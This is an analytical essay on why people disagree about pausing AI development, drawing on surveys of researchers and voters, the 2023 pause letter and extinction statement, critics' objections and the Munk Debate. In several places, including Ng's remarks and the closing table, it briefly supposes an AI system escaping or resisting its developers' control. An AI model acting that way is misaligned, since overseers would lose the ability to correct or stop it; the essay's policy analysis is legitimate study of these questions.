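Focusing on root disagreements also makes values look less important. In Koçak and colleagues' count, values accounted for 11.1% of root disagreements over existential risk but 16.0% of all disagreements, close to their 16.6% share of the premises. They write that their conclusions hold either way, but values are barely underrepresented when all disagreements are counted, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

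Setting derivative clashes aside makes sense. Someone who calls AI research reckless only because he expects it to kill everyone would stop calling it reckless if he changed his forecast. But language models were used to classify clashes as derivative, and this was one of the less reliable steps. For existential risk, the first two models both matched the final classification in only 72.5% of cases.

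Koçak and colleagues chose Fridman's podcast because it is prominent, the conversations are long, and he asks about values as well as technology. They acknowledge that the discussions tend towards scientific and technological arguments. One host's guests are not a fair sample of everyone with a stake in AI, and Fridman may seldom invite people whose main objection is that nobody asked for their consent.

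Some guests disagreed sharply about values. Several were content for machines to carry on Earth's legacy after humans are gone. One thought extinction by AI would be less bad than by a biological disaster, because AI would probably have some higher purpose that kept the universe interesting. Others argued that a world without conscious beings would have no value. Two people on opposite sides of that argument could agree on how likely human extinction is and still disagree about whether to prevent it.

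### Comparing people who disagree about what to do

The pace of AI development and deployment was the most common topic in the podcast data. The models assigned it 427 conclusions, compared with 209 for existential risk and 157 for regulation. Koçak and colleagues did not pair up the conclusions on pace or regulation. Only one of the arguments they catalogued about existential risk called for a halt to AI development, and only one speaker made it. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence about why people disagree over a pause.

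An example from Koçak and colleagues' comparison of views on jobs suggests that values come up more when people argue about what to do. OpenAI's Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs, but Altman saw no cause for concern, while Dalio thought governments should treat the change as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements were about causes and two were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them calls for urgent action. This is only one pair, and Koçak and colleagues call such an even split rare in their data.

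Sceptics' comments in the adversarial collaboration also show that someone's risk estimate can be a poor guide to their views on policy. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high.

The second sceptic's view is sensible for policies with small downsides. Suppose a policy would halve either risk, and score those deaths as a loss of 100. The policy's expected benefit is 0.5 if the risk is 1% and 12.5 if it is 25%. If its downsides score 0.3, it is worthwhile at both levels of risk, but if they score 5, it is worthwhile only at 25%. The sceptic could still support the policy with larger downsides at 1% by treating the limit on risk as a fixed standard, as nuclear regulators do. With either the policy with small downsides or a fixed standard, it would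 not matter much to him whether the risk was nearer 1% or 25%, though the project set out to explain differences of that size.

Other people seem relaxed about much higher risks. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Karger takes this as a sign that even very smart people handle small probabilities badly. Sorting people by their estimates would put Khan among the worried and the sceptic who found 1% alarming among the unworried.

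Karger also wonders whether researchers are "focused on the wrong thing". He suggests that groups whose risk estimates differ tenfold might agree on policies such as making AI developers liable for harm. He had not tested this, but it would explain how people could work together without settling their argument about risk.

A study could fully explain why people disagree about the size of the risk without explaining any of their disagreement over pausing. Suppose four groups of equal size agree that a pause would remove a quarter of the risk. They disagree about how large the risk is and about how much the benefits lost to a pause are worth, because some care more than others about people who would die waiting for cures.

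| Risk without a pause | Gain from pausing | Forgone benefits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.2 | Pause |
| 20% | 5 | 8 | No pause |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Pause |
| 2% | 0.5 | 8 | No pause |

People's verdicts on slowing AI here depend entirely on how much weight they give to the forgone benefits. Researchers who paired people who put the risk at 20% with people who put it at 2% would correctly find that they differed in their forecasts and causal beliefs, but those beliefs don't affect the verdicts.

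Real disputes are probably less clear-cut than this, and there is some evidence that forecasts also matter in disputes about pausing. Participants in the Center for Effective Altruism's 2023 debate argued about a pause itself, yet Manheim thought most of their differences were about predictions. However, most of them came from a community that shares many values, so values probably divided them less than they divide the public.

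A more direct test would be to recruit people who disagree about a pause, whatever their risk estimates, and ask each of them how much risk a pause would remove, what would be lost by pausing, and what probability of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Koçak and colleagues could start with the data they already have. Pairing each of their 218 optimistic conclusions about the pace of AI with each of their 125 pessimistic ones would give about 27,000 pairs. Someone would first have to check which speakers wanted AI to slow down, since a person can be optimistic about the pace of AI because they expect it to be slow.

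## How well stated risk predicts support for slowing AI

Pollsters often ask people how dangerous AI is and whether its development should slow down. If the people who see more danger also want a slower pace, they may want it because they think a catastrophe is likely, or because they tolerate less risk, expect less benefit from AI or have more faith in a pause.

To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask the same people about the risk, their tolerance for it, AI's benefits and the effect of a pause. Researchers could then compare people whose answers differ on only one question.

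Studies would also have to account for whether people think a pause would reduce the risk, because a higher risk strengthens the case for a pause only if the pause would remove some of it. If half of the people studied think a pause would help and the rest think it would do nothing, averaging across them would show a moderate effect of stated risk that is not found in either group.

No published survey seems to include all these questions. The existing ones cover perceived danger and policy preferences, and some also cover trust or expected benefits.

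### The pace researchers preferred in 2023

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that, of the 675 who answered, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

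Opinion may have shifted since. In the survey Sandle reported in 2026, a majority favoured slowing or stopping AI, though part of the difference may be because that survey asked a different question.

In 2023, the median researcher put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, and about a third of researchers wanted slower progress. Those who wanted slower progress may have been mostly people with high risk estimates, so these figures don't establish that many researchers have a low tolerance for risk.

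On the first extinction question, Grace and colleagues found that 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample, at least 12% of researchers put the risk that high and still did not want slower progress. The totals don't show how many of the researchers who wanted slower progress also put the risk at 10% or more, and it could be anywhere from none to all of them.

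Researchers who saw a high risk but did not want slower progress may have doubted that slowing down would make AI safer, or preferred another remedy; they were not necessarily unusually tolerant of risk. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress.

Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article breaks down the preferred pace by estimated risk, but the data would allow it. Of the 2,778 participants, 2,704 gave probabilities for AI's long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so at least 601 of the 675 who answered the pace question must have given them too. A sample of that size would give an analysis about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.11. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes open-source code by Tom Adamczewski that anyone can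 use to analyse the data. Such an analysis could also test whether expected benefits predict the preferred pace, but not whether risk tolerance does, because the survey did not measure it.

### Experts and voters

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 118 AI experts with 396 registered US voters. In October 2023, both groups rated how likely each of 18 risks, ranging from weaker privacy to human extinction, was to happen in the next decade or two. They also rated each risk's impact on society from negligible to catastrophic. They then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

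Likelihood and impact correspond roughly to the probability and the loss in the rule for judging a pause. Many surveys combine them in a single question about concern. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and were more inclined to slow or pause AI. The difference in preferred pace was far too large to be due to chance.

The first difference may explain the second, but comparing two groups cannot establish that. Voters and experts also differ in what they know about AI and how much their careers depend on it. Within each group, people who rated the risks higher may have been no more likely to favour a slowdown than others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated the share of each group that favoured each pace, but did not link each person's choice to their risk ratings. They have published the anonymised data, so other researchers could check whether the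 two are related.

The experts may also be unrepresentative. The team emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and only 120 agreed to take part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that researchers who were especially worried or relaxed may have been more likely to respond.

### Perceived risk and trust

The most direct evidence comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. The paper measured perceived risk by how strongly people agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. It measured support for slowing AI with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. The correlation between perceived risk and support was 0.60, which is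 strong for a survey.

Bullock and colleagues then tested whether perceived risk still predicted support after they allowed for other differences between people. Age, gender, politics, experience with AI and other background factors explained 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when each factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

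| Factor | Before adding perceived risk | After adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 |

On the seven-point scale for support, 0.49 standard deviations is about three-quarters of a point. The effects of trust in companies and in the technology roughly halve after controlling for perceived risk. People who trust AI companies may oppose a slowdown partly because they think the companies will keep AI safe, or people who already think AI is safe may find its makers easier to trust. A survey that questions people only once cannot show which came first.

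Trust in government may predict support for slowing AI partly because people support policies they think governments can enforce. Two of the three questions used to measure trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and people who thought so were more supportive of slowing it. When Bullock and colleagues used only the third question, which asked about trust in governments, the effect fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

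However, the study did not measure perceived risk as a probability. Two people who both see a 5% chance of disaster may disagree about whether AI "may be harmful" because only one of them finds 5% alarming, so some of the 0.49 could reflect differences in risk tolerance. The survey also did not ask about AI's benefits, and its only measure related to values was political orientation, which barely predicted support for slowing AI. Other values, such as views on consent or future generations, could still influence support.

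*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans whether they supported further AI development, what effect they expected future AI to have on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life, and whether the benefits of further development outweigh the risks. A person's answer to the last question combines how large the person thinks the benefits are, how large they think the risks are, and what trade between them they would accept. It should predict support well, but it cannot show which of the three matters most.

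### When tolerance does the work

Even a survey that asked for exact probabilities could mislead. Suppose six people each want AI to slow down if they think the risk is higher than the most they would accept.

| Respondent | Stated risk | Acceptance threshold | Wants AI to slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% | No |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | No |
| 3 | 6% | 30% | No |
| 4 | 8% | 1% | Yes |
| 5 | 9% | 2% | Yes |
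| 6 | 10% | 3% | Yes |

Stated risk strongly predicts these people's views on slowing AI, with a correlation of 0.93, but their estimates don't affect which side they take. If respondents 1 and 6 swapped estimates, respondent 1 would still oppose a slowdown at 10% and respondent 6 would still want one at 4%. Swapping their thresholds instead would make both change sides.

This pattern could arise if people who object to risking lives also come to believe that the risk is higher, much as the essays on the morality of capital punishment changed readers' beliefs about its effects. If a survey recorded only the second and last columns, persuading respondent 6 that the risk is 4% would seem to be enough to end the disagreement.

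Asking about thresholds would help, but an ordinary regression could still mislead. For these six people, it gives standardised effects of 0.40 for stated risk and −0.64 for the threshold. The regression attributes part of the verdict to stated risk because it fits straight-line trends, while each person's verdict depends on whether their stated risk exceeds their threshold. It would be more reliable to ask people whether they would still want a slowdown if the risk were half or twice their estimate.

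### The October 2025 poll

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll is more recent, but the institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence and had an interest in the result. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Respondents could support more than one approach.

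The published results group respondents by how well they could identify what AI can already do, but do not link each person's view of the danger to their view of a pause.

| | High knowledge | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm without proper safeguards | 67% | 52% | 30% |
| Call possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
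| Call curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Was a pause among their three most popular approaches? | No | No | Yes, second |

The people who knew most saw the most danger, but a pause was not among their favourite policies. They preferred to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals. They were also the most likely to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop AI, so they may have wanted a policy that lets safe systems through. This preference would look puzzling in a survey that recorded only perceived danger.

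The low-knowledge group ranked a pause higher, but that does not mean more of them supported one. They may have been less enthusiastic about every approach. They were also among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, at 39%. Some people may have agreed with whatever the pollster proposed.

### What the question offers

Support for a pause depends on what kind of pause people have in mind. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the worry that careless rivals would take the lead. Someone who thinks a pause would help only if everyone joined could prefer slower progress in that survey but oppose a law that bound only American companies.

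The American poll's phrase "until safety is proven" gives the pause an attractive purpose without mentioning any drawbacks. Respondents may imagine delays of anywhere from a few months to decades. The "indefinite pause" that Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered makes a permanent halt easier to imagine, so someone who would accept a two-year pause might choose "slow down" instead. Their question was also about what people should do about AI's risks, so a respondent who thinks faster progress would produce better defences could choose to accelerate for the sake of safety.

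People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Bullock and colleagues asked respondents how much they agreed with supporting government regulation that slows AI, and how much they agreed with opposing it. Support averaged 4.90 on a scale from 1 to 7, so consistent respondents would have averaged 3.10 for opposition. The actual average was 3.40, which suggests a mild tendency to agree with both. In the 2025 poll, 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, so at least 4% must have supported both. Making people choose one policy avoids this problem but doesn't measure how strongly they feel.

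Attitude scales may also fail to measure the benefits a policy would give up. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for banning some advanced forms of it, such as systems smarter than humans. The gap would probably be wider if people thought a ban would give up much larger benefits than a slowdown. Some respondents may think ordinary AI tools would provide most of those benefits anyway. Others may have expressed general unease about AI without comparing the two policies.

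That unease need not be about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test did not measure support for a slowdown. But a person who expects AI to take her job may see delay as a gain. The forgone benefits in the rule are then negative, so she should support a pause even if she puts the probability of catastrophe at zero.

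Kestin and Soares's survey at the Harvard event came close to testing whether support for slowing AI changes when stated risk does. As the audience's average risk estimate rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But the survey had no question about slowing AI, and someone who calls the risk a priority may want more safety research rather than a slowdown.

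A randomised experiment could test whether support for a pause depends on what people expect it to achieve. All participants would read the same estimate of the danger, but half would read that all major developers had agreed to pause and the other half that only American companies had. If support were much higher in the first group, the difference would come from those expectations rather than the stated risk.

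## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

In 2023, two nonprofits published short statements about the dangers of AI for people to sign. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Many supporters and critics explained their decisions. Judging by their explanations, they often disagreed about what a pause, or even a signature, would achieve, rather than about probabilities or values.

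### What each text claimed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the pause to write shared rules to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It has 31,810 signatures.

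The letter gives no probability of catastrophe. It asks whether we should let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs or eventually replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. It then says that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This puts the burden of proof on developers, which is a value judgement. As a precedent, a footnote cites an international principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That principle is laxer than the letter's own demand that systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Someone who expects enormous benefits might call a 1% chance of disaster reasonable, but could hardly say that a system with that risk meets the letter's demand.

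The May statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is a single sentence. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same kind. It proposes no policy and gives no probability of extinction. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

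Even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign the extinction statement. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI unlikely, but about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. They could consistently rank the two dangers together, or refuse to because a nuclear war that left survivors would still be a terrible disaster.

Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the May statement after criticising the March letter. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* notes that few people at the leading labs had signed the first letter, and that Altman supported a government licence for makers of the largest models. Rejecting the letter and signing the statement are consistent. Suppose M puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, on the usual scale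 where catastrophe is a loss of 100. M thinks more safety research would remove one percentage point of risk and cause a loss of 0.1, while a six-month pause would remove no risk and cause a loss of 0.5. M should therefore sign the statement and reject the letter.

N, by contrast, thinks AI has almost no chance of killing everyone but a 50% chance of badly damaging public trust and employment, which N counts as a loss of 10. If a pause gave regulators time to cut that chance to 40%, it would reduce the expected loss by 1 while causing a loss of 0.5. N should therefore sign the letter, and might well think the statement was about the wrong danger.

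### Why early signatories signed

Many of the letter's early signatories resembled N. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of the letter. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi disagreed with "almost every line" of it, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. But they all agreed that AI companies were moving too fast.

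Most of these signatories wanted the letter to influence others. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more reliable, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

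Someone could believe that a pause would achieve nothing and still sign the 2023 pause letter if it seemed likely to bring about better regulation. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who signed, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of support for a pause.

The signatories worried about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, weapons, concentrated power and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data. Most mentioned lost jobs. They also complained that developers were releasing systems that nobody understood. All of them were hopeful about some part of AI.

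One signatory, the software researcher James Koppel, came close to giving an acceptance threshold. He argued that if powerful AI has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, we should not pursue it. This position depends on his tolerance for risk as well as his estimate of the danger. Someone who shared that estimate, whatever it was, but accepted risk as readily as the γ = 1 society in Jones's model might still pursue it.

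The study has a small sample and no comparison group of people who refused to sign. Its questionnaire covered whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but not how likely respondents thought extinction was, so the finding about apocalyptic fears rests on what they volunteered. The Future of Life Institute had also personally approached hundreds of experts before publishing the letter, and their reasons for signing may have differed from those of the thousands who added their names later.

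### How signatories judged the letter afterwards

No six-month pause followed, but several signatories thought within weeks that the letter had worked. Reiner believed, but wasn't sure, that companies had slowed. Perilli said nothing else could have attracted as much attention from the press and regulators. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and said the proposal could help build the political will for them.

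The six-month pause lost support as a policy, even among people who had signed the letter. The Center for Effective Altruism could not find anyone to defend it in its debate later that year. The institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence replaced the six-month limit with conditions about safety and public support, and has attracted more than four times as many signatures as the letter.

AI company employees have moved towards the pause letter's position. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown. They may still not think the 2023 letter was right. Amodei, who signed the May extinction statement but not the pause letter, still thinks slowing down that early would have made little sense.

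### Critics who thought the danger was remote

Two of the best-known critics were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their April 2023 conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, is mostly about facts and forecasts.

LeCun had no doubt that AI would eventually match or surpass people in every domain, probably within a few decades. He thought the danger was low because he expected engineers to give such systems good objectives. He considered it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be unable to make it behave well. He added that the wish to dominate evolved in social species and would not arise in machines unless people designed it in. He also considered detailed safety work premature, comparing it to designing seat belts before cars existed.

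Ng thought that an AI system escaping human control was implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. The Future of Life Institute had cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on restrictions for research that combined DNA from different organisms, as a precedent for its proposed pause. Ng thought those restrictions were a good idea because a new virus could escape from a laboratory and no government could switch it off, but he rejected the comparison because a government can make a company shut down its servers.

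This example shows that Ng supported restricting research where he saw a plausible route to irreversible harm. He did not see one for AI. Evidence that an AI system could copy itself beyond its developer's reach would bear directly on that view, but it would not answer his other objections. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), he also argued that a pause was unworkable without governments, that government enforcement would damage competition and innovation, and that the pause would slow useful products while doing little good.

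LeCun argued more from values. He said that calls to delay research seemed to him like a new wave of obscurantism, and he compared AI to the printing press. Printing helped cause a couple of centuries of religious war in Europe, but it also spread science and democracy, and he judged the overall effect to be good. Someone who gives more weight to the people killed in those wars might disagree. But we can't infer from the example what risk of extinction LeCun would accept, because Europe survived the wars and benefited from printing afterward.

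An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial revealed real harm, the developer should stop deploying that product. He distinguished real harm from potential or imagined harm, and cited cars and aircraft, which became safer after people saw what went wrong. The letter would have required people to be confident in a system's safety before developing it, rather than correcting it after it caused harm.

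LeCun's rule makes sense only if the first serious harm is small enough to survive. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, feared that with AI "you only have one shot at getting something right". Their seemingly opposed attitudes to risk may both follow from their forecasts of how disasters begin. Koçak and colleagues traced LeCun's disagreement with Yampolskiy to much the same question.

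LeCun gave a different explanation when asked why his old friend Bengio had signed. He said that Bengio's political opinions differed slightly from his own and that Bengio saw it as intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit. That would make their disagreement partly one of values. But this is LeCun's account of an opponent's motives, and it doesn't mention any difference in how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

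### Critics who worried about present harms

The letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Four of the people who wrote it, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. They said in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of urgent problems, which covers worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

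Part of their objection is about values. *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) quotes them calling longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future, a "dangerous ideology". Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Someone who shares this view may think we owe more to people AI is already hurting than to people who might never exist.

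People can worry about extinction without holding longtermist values. A 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. To dismiss that risk, one has to think the probability is far below 1% or refuse to multiply speculative probabilities by large losses. Bender seems to think the probability is tiny. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm* (2024), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna contrast existing harms with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

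The other part of the objection is that attention to extinction crowds out attention to other harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need" now. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued that people could talk about both.

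An example separates the two parts. Suppose the effort against present harms does 10 units of good, and a campaign about extinction does 3 units but diverts a fraction k of that effort. The campaign is worthwhile if k is below 30%. Someone who cares three times as much about present harms would value the effort against them at 30 units, and should support the campaign only if k is below 10%. If the campaign diverts no effort, nobody can complain of distraction, however much they care about present harms. If extinction is impossible, the campaign does no good and any diversion is a loss.

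k could be negative, because a frightening story about AI might make politicians more willing to regulate all of it. The letter included proposals that would help with present harms, such as audits, watermarks and liability, and its four critics agreed with some of its recommendations. The institute pointed out that in the same week another organisation asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But Hanna and Bender complained that the voluntary commitments AI executives made at the White House in the summer of 2023 were toothless and hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones. These examples don't settle the question, because we don't know what regulators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

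The signatories provide another reason to doubt that values explain the split. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in Kenya, companies that profit from publicly funded science, and AI's energy use. Gebru and Bender had very similar complaints, but they attacked the letter because they expected it to point regulators at the wrong problems, while Winfield signed it because he hoped it would get regulators to act.

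Bender, one of the critics, was still describing warnings from AI companies as a distraction in May 2026, according to the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (*AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

### Too short, unworkable or self-serving

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it did not go far enough. According to Mowshowitz's *On the FLI Open Letter* (2023), Yudkowsky called it a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing, but thought a six-month pause was far too short.

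Ng also thought that six months would make little difference, because he expected human-level AI to take perhaps fifty years, of which half a year is 1%. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that this pause would remove almost none of the risk, although Yudkowsky put the risk above 90% and Ng thought it negligible. A longer pause might win Yudkowsky's support but would strengthen Ng's opposition.

Other critics expected rivals to ignore a pause. In Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), the technology investor Daniel Petre asked whether anyone really thought China or Russia would stop if the American companies did. The institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But a pause that short may also be too short for safety researchers to achieve much.

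Ng's objection to government enforcement is harder to classify. He called it anti-competitive, a terrible precedent and bad innovation policy. He was partly predicting that officials would later halt other useful technologies they did not understand. He may also believe that governments should not have such a power at all, in which case better evidence about AI would not change his mind.

Finally, some critics distrusted the people behind the letter. Elon Musk signed it, and his foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI and give other companies, including many that employed signatories, time to catch up. The article accepts that the letter correctly identified several risks, including a loss of control, so this objection does not come from a low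 estimate of the danger.

The May statement attracted the opposite suspicion. Its signatories included the heads of the leading companies, and Hanna and Bender accused AI firms of using frightening language to distract regulators from the harm the firms were already doing. Both suspicions are reasons to give a signature less weight, but neither makes AI less dangerous. The worry about catching up also matters to what a pause would achieve, if the companies that gained time were less careful than OpenAI.

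### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Bengio and Tegmark for the resolution, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against it. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which had consulted Bengio on the letter.

The resolution mentions neither benefits nor a pause, so the debaters could argue their whole case without saying what risk they would accept. It also gives no probability, and listeners could interpret "poses" differently. One might think that AI poses a threat if there is any real chance of extinction, and another only if the chance is substantial. If both estimated the chance at 2%, the first would vote for the resolution and the second against it.

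In a survey from the same month, about 13% of US adults thought there was no chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and half gave a probability of about 15% or more. If such a population voted on the resolution, 87% would support it if a threat meant any chance above zero, and about half would if it meant at least a 15% chance. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the Toronto audience supported the resolution before the debate. We cannot tell from that number alone how dangerous the audience thought AI was.

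The phrase "research and development" also raises the question of whether governments should regulate research. In his conversation with Ng, LeCun had said that they should regulate products and leave research alone, arguing that research produces the knowledge to make technology safer. This is reasonable if harm begins when a company releases a product, but someone who fears that a system could escape during training would consider the research itself dangerous. So a disagreement about when harm begins can look like one about scientific freedom.

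A vote on the resolution is also a poor guide to views on pausing. Vardi signed the letter but might have voted against the resolution, since he said that "Doomsday is not upon us". Altman, who signed a warning about extinction, might have voted for the resolution even though he had criticised the proposed pause. But Bengio, Tegmark and LeCun each took a side in the debate that matched his view of a pause.

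### What the American public thought

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, surveyed 2,407 US adults about the May statement within days of its publication. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

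The same people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean was 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%. These estimates may not mean much. In the group's April survey, which offered verbal options instead of percentages, about 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, 68% said they worried about AI's harmful effects a little or not at all in daily life, which is surprising if half of them saw at least a 15% chance of extinction. Elsey and Moss do not report whether people with higher estimates were more likely to agree with the statement.

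A follow-up survey asked people to explain their answers. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and a colleague sorted the comments of 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
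| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |

The most common reason for opposition, that other issues should take priority, is the hardest to interpret because it can reflect either forecasts or values. Some opponents said that climate change would kill us long before AI could, which is a forecast. Others found it excessive to compare AI with nuclear war, perhaps because they thought an AI disaster less likely or less severe. A few wanted resources to go to social movements, which suggests different values. Other priorities were mentioned by 43% of younger opponents and 28% of older ones.

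The statement's wording probably encouraged this answer by naming two rival dangers. Moss points out that people who reject the comparison might still support action to reduce the risk from AI. Few opponents of the statement mentioned AI's benefits, but supporting it didn't mean giving any up. A similar survey about the March letter might have found many more objections based on those benefits.

The sample was not representative of the US population, and people do not always know why they hold an opinion. Someone who just dislikes alarming predictions may say that climate change is more urgent, because that sounds like a better reason.

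### Sorting the objections

The table assigns each objection to the part of the decision it mainly concerns.

| Objection | Who raised it | Main component | What might change the objector's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI is very unlikely | LeCun, Ng | Catastrophe probability | An AI system that resists its developers' control |
| A pause would delay useful products | Ng | Forgone benefits | Evidence that existing models provide most of the benefits |
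| Rivals would not stop | Petre | Pause effect | An agreement that inspectors can verify |
| Six months is too short | Yudkowsky | Pause effect | A much longer pause |
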